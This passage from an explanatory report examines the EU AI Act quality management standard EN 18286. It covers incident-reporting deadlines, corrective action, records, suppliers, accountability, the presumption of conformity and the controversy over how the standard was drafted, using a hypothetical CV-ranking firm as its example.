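| Recipient | Market surveillance authorities where the incident occurred | "Competent authorities" |
| Changes to the system during the investigation | None that could affect later findings on the cause before informing the authorities | No such limit |

These time limits are maximums, and in most cases Article 73 requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The draft also requires a report once the provider finds a link at least reasonably plausible. Because it gives the time limits in the next sentence, a reader could easily conclude that the 15 days start when the provider finds the link. Under Article 73, they start when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which may be much earlier.

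These invented dates show the difference. On 6 March 2028, an employer reviews its recruitment and finds that the ranker put 40% of qualified applicants under 50 in the top fifth, but only 15% of those over 50. Its lawyers conclude that nothing justifies the gap. The employer tells the firm on 8 March. On 15 March, the firm's engineers discover that the ranker marks down applicants with early graduation years.

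| Rule | Start of the period | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, from the firm's awareness | 8 March | 23 March |
| Article 73, from the employer's awareness | 6 March | 21 March |
| Article 73, widespread infringement, from the firm's awareness | 8 March | 10 March |
| Draft clause 9.5, from the causal link | 15 March | 30 March |

A firm that followed the last line could be a week late or more. It should in any case report on 15 March, or earlier if it already thinks a link is reasonably likely. Article 26 also requires the employer to inform the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident, so its two-day delay would be a separate problem. It is unclear whether the employer's awareness starts the firm's reporting period or matters only when the employer files the report itself, so counting from the earlier date is safer.

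The two-day limit for widespread infringements matters to a company that sells the same software in several countries. These infringements include breaches of EU law protecting individuals, where the breach harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than those where it originated or the provider is based. If the firm is Danish and the same version is rejecting older applicants in Germany and France, it may have until 10 March, five days before its engineers find the cause. It could then realistically submit only an incomplete first report. A firm that relied on the draft alone would not know about the shorter limit.

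Annex ZA of the draft links clause 9.5 to Article 17(1)(i) but has no entry for Article 73. Following the clause would therefore support a firm's claim that it has reporting procedures, but not that it reported on time. A firm that wrote its procedure from the draft should compare the procedure with clause 9.6.1, the corresponding clause in the published standard, and take the starting dates and the rule on widespread infringements from Article 73.

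The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by August 2025. It announced a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In the draft, it confirmed that Article 73 covers widespread infringements as well as serious incidents (European Commission, 2025). The consultation ended on 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published the final version by early December 2026.

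artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a copy of the legal text, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the Digital Omnibus did not move it. But the rules that classify recruitment software as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the CV firm probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

The Digital Omnibus changed who receives some reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, receives them if the same company or group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, or if a high-risk system is integrated into a very large online platform. A 40-person firm that buys its language model from another company and sells directly to employers would normally report to national authorities.

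### Correcting the fault and telling others

The age discrimination is also a nonconformity, so draft clause 9.6 requires the firm to control the problem, deal with its consequences, work out how far it extends, find the cause, and check whether similar faults exist or could occur elsewhere. The firm must then take corrective action in proportion to the severity, review whether the action worked and, if necessary, change the QMS.

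For the ranker, the firm would disable the faulty version for every employer. Removing graduation years might not be enough, because the model could infer age from the length of a career or from old software skills. The firm would therefore have to measure the gap again after the correction. It must also keep an untouched copy of the faulty model and its logs, because overwriting them with a retrained model could destroy evidence of the cause. Article 73 forbids this during an investigation until the firm has informed the authorities. If the investigation finds that the QMS was inadequate, draft clause 10.2 requires an extra review of the whole system.

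For point (j), draft clause 7.3.3 requires the provider to "handle" communication with authorities, notified bodies, other companies, customers and interested parties, but requires defined procedures only for authorities. When a nonconformity occurs, the provider must notify, as applicable, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and deployers. A missing training record would also be a nonconformity, but the words "relevant" and "as applicable" mean the firm need not notify employers about it.

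The firm must tell employers that the ranking was unlawful, but the clause does not require anyone to tell the applicants who were ranked too low. The draft also sets no time limit for these notifications, whereas Article 20 of the Act requires the provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately. Annex ZA has no entry for Article 20, so the firm needs to include the requirement for immediate action in its own procedure.

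The draft also requires the provider to be able to answer an authority's reasoned request within an appropriate time and supply logs under the provider's control. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents too. Under the Digital Omnibus, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for the material where necessary. The equality bodies may keep any power they have under other laws to approach the provider or deployer directly.

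### Keeping records

All of this depends on records, which point (k) and draft clause 4.5 cover. The firm's general procedure for bias testing is a QMS document, while the result of the bias test on version 3.2 of the ranker belongs in that product's technical documentation.

QMS documents must be suitable for auditors, easy to retrieve and in an official EU language. The provider must control versions, protect documents from loss or misuse, and have each change approved by the original approver or someone else with the background to judge it. For example, an engineer who wanted to raise the permitted gap between men and women from 5 points to 10 would need this approval.

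Draft clause 9.1.1 extends version control to the product. The provider must be able to link each version to its documents and to every company in the supply chain that received it. The clause recommends but does not require linking each version to its model and datasets. Without that link, the firm could tell which employers had the faulty ranker but might struggle to find out which training data caused the fault.

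The draft's retention rule is hard to follow. Documents must remain available for at least the lifetime of the AI system, as the provider defines it, and for at least as long as the resulting evidence, or for whatever period the law specifies. The rule also refers to clause 4.6.4.3, which does not exist in the draft. Article 18 of the Act is much clearer. It requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and QMS documents for ten years after placing the system on the market. If the firm retired the ranker in 2032, it would still have to keep the files until 2038.

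Article 19 sets a separate minimum retention period of six months for logs. That may be too short for recruitment, where a rejected applicant might bring a claim eight months later. The firm has to choose a longer period that it can justify under data protection law, since the logs contain personal data.

### Resources and suppliers

For point (l), draft clause 7.1 requires the provider to consider staff and their skills, technical knowledge, infrastructure, time and measures to secure supply. A small software company might depend most on a language model rented from a much larger company. If the supplier withdrew the model or changed its terms, the small company might have to replace a central part of the ranker and assess the product again. It could prepare by testing a second model.

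Draft clause 9.2 applies to bought-in components, data and services. The provider needs written criteria for choosing suppliers, based on their reliability, their ability to meet its requirements and the effect of what they supply on the AI system. It must also monitor and re-evaluate suppliers and keep records of its checks. For instance, a company that sells labelled CVs should be able to explain who labelled them and by what rules. The provider could also have its own recruiters relabel a sample and compare the results.

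The provider must keep everything it gets from suppliers under the control of its QMS. This is difficult with a rented model that the supplier can change without notice. The provider could insist on a fixed version and run its acceptance tests before moving to a new one. If the supplier refuses, the provider has to watch for unannounced changes and treat them as unintended changes under clause 9.3.

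The Act is stricter than the draft on agreements with suppliers. Draft clause 9.2.4 only recommends telling suppliers what the provider requires, whereas Article 25(4) obliges both sides to set out the necessary information, technical access and other assistance in a written agreement. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower limit applying to SMEs. Because the duty also binds the supplier, it gives a small firm some leverage over a large one.

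Free and open-source components are exempt from that duty, except for general-purpose AI models. A firm that downloads such a model free of charge may never deal with its developer, and it is unclear whether accepting a standard licence would count as the written agreement.

### Who answers for what

The accountability framework of point (m) starts with top management, which under draft clause 5.1 must ensure that the QMS has a quality policy, objectives and resources and achieves its intended results. Top management must also ensure that the QMS forms part of the company's ordinary processes, so a manual that only the compliance officer uses would not be enough.

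Clause 5.3 of the draft requires top management to assign individual roles responsibility for keeping the QMS in line with the standard and for reporting its performance to top management. Management must also assign responsibility for ensuring that the risk management system addresses fundamental rights, health and safety, for reviewing legal requirements and for following technical developments. One specific role must oversee risk management and the approval of risk controls. The company must document these roles and tell its staff about them.

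In a firm of 40 people, one person will hold several roles. The draft does not forbid the engineer who builds the model from also approving its risk controls, although a second reviewer would be more likely to notice a weak test. The firm should name a deputy for incident reports, because a two-day limit can expire while the responsible person is on holiday. The draft permits but does not require a channel for staff to raise concerns. A company that sets one up should offer confidentiality or anonymity and protect people from reprisals.

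Clause 5.3.4 allows the firm to outsource any of these roles, but the firm remains responsible for making sure the work complies with the QMS and the law. If it hires a consultant to file incident reports and the consultant misses the deadline, the firm has still broken Article 73. It may be able to recover its losses from the consultant under their contract, but authorities will treat the firm as the provider.

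## What following the standard proves and how commentators read it

### The limits of the presumption

A company that follows EN 18286:2026 gains a presumption of conformity only for the provisions listed in Annex ZA, and only by meeting the clauses listed beside them. For the CV firm, that presumption covers the organisation but very little about the software, so a perfect QMS file would not show that the ranker treats applicants fairly.

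The first sentence of Article 17(1) requires a QMS that ensures compliance with the Act. According to the remark on this sentence in the published Annex ZA, the standard does not by itself ensure that a provider meets all the Act's requirements. The draft's remark was circular: "Covered to the extent the obligations are covered by Article 17". In its announcement, CEN-CENELEC also calls the standard only a "step towards regulatory compliance".

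The published annex marks paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 17 as not covered. Paragraph 2 is the proportionality rule. Paragraph 3 lets a provider that already runs a QMS under sector law, such as a maker of medical devices, build the AI elements into it. Paragraph 4 treats certain financial institutions as meeting most of Article 17 through their existing governance rules. All three paragraphs ease the provider's obligations, so omitting them from the standard adds no duties, but a company that relies on one must justify that reliance without help from the standard.

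Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the cited standard as "in force", which could mislead readers because following it is still voluntary. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw the citation if the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to the standard, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman.

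Because the CV firm carries out its own conformity assessment, the presumption matters mainly if an authority asks questions later. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof. The authority has to identify a failing, whereas without the presumption the CV firm has to show how it meets each of the thirteen points.

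### Whether the presumption reaches Article 17

The standard may not be able to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40(1) of the Act grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. Article 40(1) also refers to high-risk AI systems that conform to harmonised standards, whereas a QMS standard sets requirements for an organisation.

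The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) follows the same division and mentions the requirements of Article 17 separately from the essential requirements. The draft standard is inconsistent about this division. A note to its definition of "essential requirement" places such requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which does not contain Article 17. Yet Annex ZA of the draft provides for a presumption of conformity with "essential requirements" and lists every point of Article 17(1) among them. If the definition applied to the annex, only the row on technical documentation would concern an essential requirement.

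There are good arguments, however, that citing the standard would have an effect on Article 17. The Commission asked for a standard on quality management and for technical specifications of Article 17. According to recital 12 of its request, the Commission cites a harmonised standard if it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. It would be odd to cite a standard written almost entirely for Article 17 if doing so had no effect on that article.

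Commentators differ in how confident they sound. CMS expects a presumption of conformity for whatever Annex ZA covers. Adam Leon Smith writes in the newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that citation "will hopefully confer" one for Article 17. Citation by the Commission makes it likely that authorities will accept the standard as evidence of compliance, but the wording of Article 40(1) leaves room for a court challenge. The CV firm can protect itself with little effort by keeping a short file that shows, point by point, how its procedures satisfy Article 17(1) itself.

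### Turning Article 17 into something an auditor can check

The law firm CMS reads the draft as an "auditable blueprint" for Article 17. It advises providers to identify the provider of each system, keep a register of legal requirements, trace each requirement to a test, and rehearse both an audit and an incident report. Employers that use the CV ranker could expect instructions that explain their part in monitoring. They could also expect a way to pass on concerns about risks, which the draft recommends but does not require. CMS also lists eleven sets of documents that it expects authorities to ask for, from supplier evaluations to records of management reviews, though authorities may ask for more or less.

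The draft supports much of this reading because it requires documents and evidence throughout. But an auditable requirement can still be easy to meet when the provider sets its own limit, as the CV firm does for the gap between qualified men and women.

CMS advises companies to copy its table of clauses into their own controls, but the table needs correcting first. It reduces Article 17(1)(c) to verification and point (d) to validation. Point (c) covers development, quality control and quality assurance, so a company that copied the table could leave out quality control during development. CMS also lists continual improvement as an Article 17 requirement, although it appears in none of the thirteen points. Finally, CMS describes telling suppliers about the provider's requirements as mandatory, but draft clause 9.2.4 uses "should".

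### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when work on the draft began, and companies held certificates for it. Adam Leon Smith gives two reasons why CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard. The first is that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. The second is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company select controls from a list, while a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to the provider.

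Both reasons fit the European Commission's request, which allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. They also fit the draft's narrow definition of quality as compliance with the law, which Smith says surprises people who don't know regulatory quality systems. But the draft also leaves the provider many choices through phrases such as "as applicable" and "proportionate to the risk", so the contrast over discretion is smaller than it sounds.

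The drafters reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001 where they could. Notes in CEN-CENELEC's draft identify the borrowed clauses, which gives a certified company a better guide than the broad correspondence table in Annex D:

| Draft clause | Source in ISO/IEC 42001 | What a certified CV firm would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, top management's duties | 5.1, modified | Quality policy and objectives derived from the law |
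| 5.2, quality policy | 5.2, modified | A policy that implements the compliance strategy |
| 6.2.1, quality objectives | 6.2, modified | Verifiable objectives for the ranker, tied to legal requirements |
| 9.6.1, correcting nonconformities | 10.2, modified | A check against the draft's wording, plus notices to authorities and employers under 7.3.3 |
| 9.6.2, records of nonconformities | 10.2, identical | Nothing in the form of the records |
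| 10.2.1.3, channel for staff concerns | B.3.3, modified | Nothing compulsory, since the channel is optional |

Annex D leaves the rows blank for clause 4.4, on the compliance strategy, and for all of clause 9, which covers the period after release. The blank for clause 9 overstates the gap, because clause 9.6 takes its rules on nonconformities from ISO/IEC 42001. The rest of clause 9, from tracing versions to reporting serious incidents, still requires a lot of work from the CV firm.

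The table understates the gap for clause 8. It pairs "Product realization" with the "Operation" clause of ISO/IEC 42001, although a firm certified to that standard may still lack requirements, test limits and validation for the ranker. CMS explains that the international standards focus on the organisation's general capability, while the draft focuses on whether each AI system conforms.

The same two rows are blank in Annex C, which compares the draft with ISO 9001, so an ISO 9001 certificate doesn't cover them either. The annex pairs the draft's clause on communication with ISO 9001's clause on communication with customers. The CV firm could start from its existing procedure for communicating with customers, but would have to extend it to authorities and notified bodies.

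CMS concludes that most organisations can "adapt rather than rebuild". That is fair for policies, management duties and document control, but too optimistic for a company whose certificate covers how it manages AI in general and which has never kept a technical file for an individual product.

### Small firms

The draft's introduction allows for the provider's size, in line with Article 17(2), but does not explain how. Adam Leon Smith reports that the draft has no specific requirements based on company size, but that its drafters took some care to avoid requirements that would not suit small companies.

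The clauses tend to scale with risk. The provider's criteria for choosing suppliers must be proportionate to the risk of the AI system, and the periodic review of the QMS should be too. Clause 5.3.4 mentions the provider's "scale and complexity", but only in a recommendation about coordinating different parts of the company. Scaling by risk doesn't help a 40-person firm much if its one product is used to decide who gets a job interview, because that product can harm as many applicants as a similar one from a company of 4,000.

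The firm can still simplify the form of its QMS. It could cover complaints, monitoring results and changes in the law in one quarterly meeting with a single set of minutes, where a large company might need three committees. Skipping validation of a new model because the engineers are busy would be different, since that would leave applicants less protected.

Many cases will fall between these two. Suppose the firm asks one recruiter instead of three to judge which past applicants were qualified. This saves money, but the results depend on one person's opinion. Because there is no presumption on proportionality, the firm would have to justify the saving itself, for example with a trial in which three recruiters agreed on nearly every application.

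### Consulting the people affected

Annex A of the draft describes how a provider should consult people whose fundamental rights a system may affect. The provider plans staff and money for the consultation, identifies who could suffer harm, sets objectives, chooses a method that participants can understand, and reports the outcome back to them. The consultation should start before design begins. If the provider cannot consult affected people directly, it should consider alternatives such as human rights organisations. The results may lead the provider to change the system's intended purpose.

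For the CV firm, this could mean meeting older job seekers, parents returning to work and disabled applicants before the engineers choose the model's training data. Someone who spent five years caring for a relative could point out the problem with career breaks long before a test on 6,000 past applications exposed it.

Annex A is only guidance, however. Draft clauses 8.3.1.2 and 8.4.2.2 refer to it, but they use "should consider", which is weaker than a recommendation to consult. Annex ZA has no row for Annex A or for consultation as a separate subject. The two clauses are part of larger clauses that Annex ZA lists for design and testing, but that does not make their "should" a requirement.

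Draft clause 8.2.3 is a little stronger. When the provider sets up its life-cycle processes, it "shall" consider, if applicable, the need to involve interested parties, including affected persons. An auditor could therefore ask the CV firm to show that it had considered involving applicants. The firm could respond with its reasons for deciding not to involve them, so the clause doesn't guarantee that applicants are consulted.

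One part of Annex A would be very strict if it were binding. It advises providers to inform people of the material risks and obtain their express consent before observing a system's effects on them during testing. A firm that validates its ranker on thousands of old applications would struggle to get every applicant's consent, and those who agreed might not be typical of the rest.

The weakness of these clauses matters because, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, harmonised standards had never before been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to make decisions about these rights.

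EN 18286 mostly leaves such decisions to the provider, subject to the law and later challenge. This keeps engineers on a committee from setting the limits of equality, but it gives the first decision to a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Consultation would be one check on that interest, so the wording "should consider" is hard to defend for recruitment software.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, views the standard favourably. CEN-CENELEC's notice of the approval says the standard will give consumers stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and that ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning. Consumers were therefore represented in the drafting, but ANEC is praising a standard it helped to write. The notice also says the standard addresses human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, though the detailed rules on these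 belong in other standards.

Adam Leon Smith also lists the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, among 17 organisations that could comment on the draft as partners or liaisons of the committee. The national standards bodies held the votes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. This confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to learn who asked for the example that calls consulting workers "essential", or why the clause above it stayed a recommendation.

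### The complaint about how the standards are made

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, has challenged this lack of openness. It objects to the procedure for all the AI Act standards and does not dispute any particular clause of EN 18286.

In January 2025, the group published figures on the membership of Joint Technical Committee 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 78 of the 143 members (55%) represented companies or consultancies. Almost a quarter of those 78 came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society accounted for 9% of the committee. Membership counts cannot show who shaped a given clause. The share of consultancies is also hard to interpret, because a consultant may work for undisclosed clients.

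When the group raised its concerns, the European Commission (2025) replied that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce and could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. On 16 July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests.

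European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found the Commission's denial of responsibility difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail, and in 2024 that these standards form part of EU law. The 2024 judgment also recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but did not settle whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

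The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the group had quoted it incompletely. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the results, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials followed the committee as non-voting observers, and a dozen officials had reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025. The Commission had already told the group that it held no documents showing affiliations.

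This reply satisfied the European Ombudsman on several points. Anjinho wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include more groups. She asked for a meeting on the remaining issues, chiefly whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

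The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The decision came on 25 November 2026, six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press for more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions.

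The European Ombudsman announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline mentions the request but not that the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The decision does not affect the citation of EN 18286. Any greater openness would come too late for the drafting of that standard's first edition, but not for the standards on risk management, bias and human oversight that the CV firm is waiting for.
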